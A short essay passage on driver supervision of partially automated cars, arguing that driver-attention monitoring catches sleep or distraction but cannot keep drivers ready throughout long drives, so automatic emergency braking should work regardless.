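Another approach is to keep the driver as supervisor but require less supervision, by limiting the automation to roads where it rarely needs help or to shorter stretches at a time. But the less often the car needs help, the less reason the driver has to expect that it will.

Monitoring seems well worth having in either case. It can detect a driver who is asleep or has been reading for ten seconds, and it places little burden on an attentive one. The evidence does not support relying on it to keep a driver ready at every moment of a two-hour drive. Carmakers should therefore assume that the driver will sometimes miss what the automation misses, and include emergency braking that works whether or not the driver is watching.
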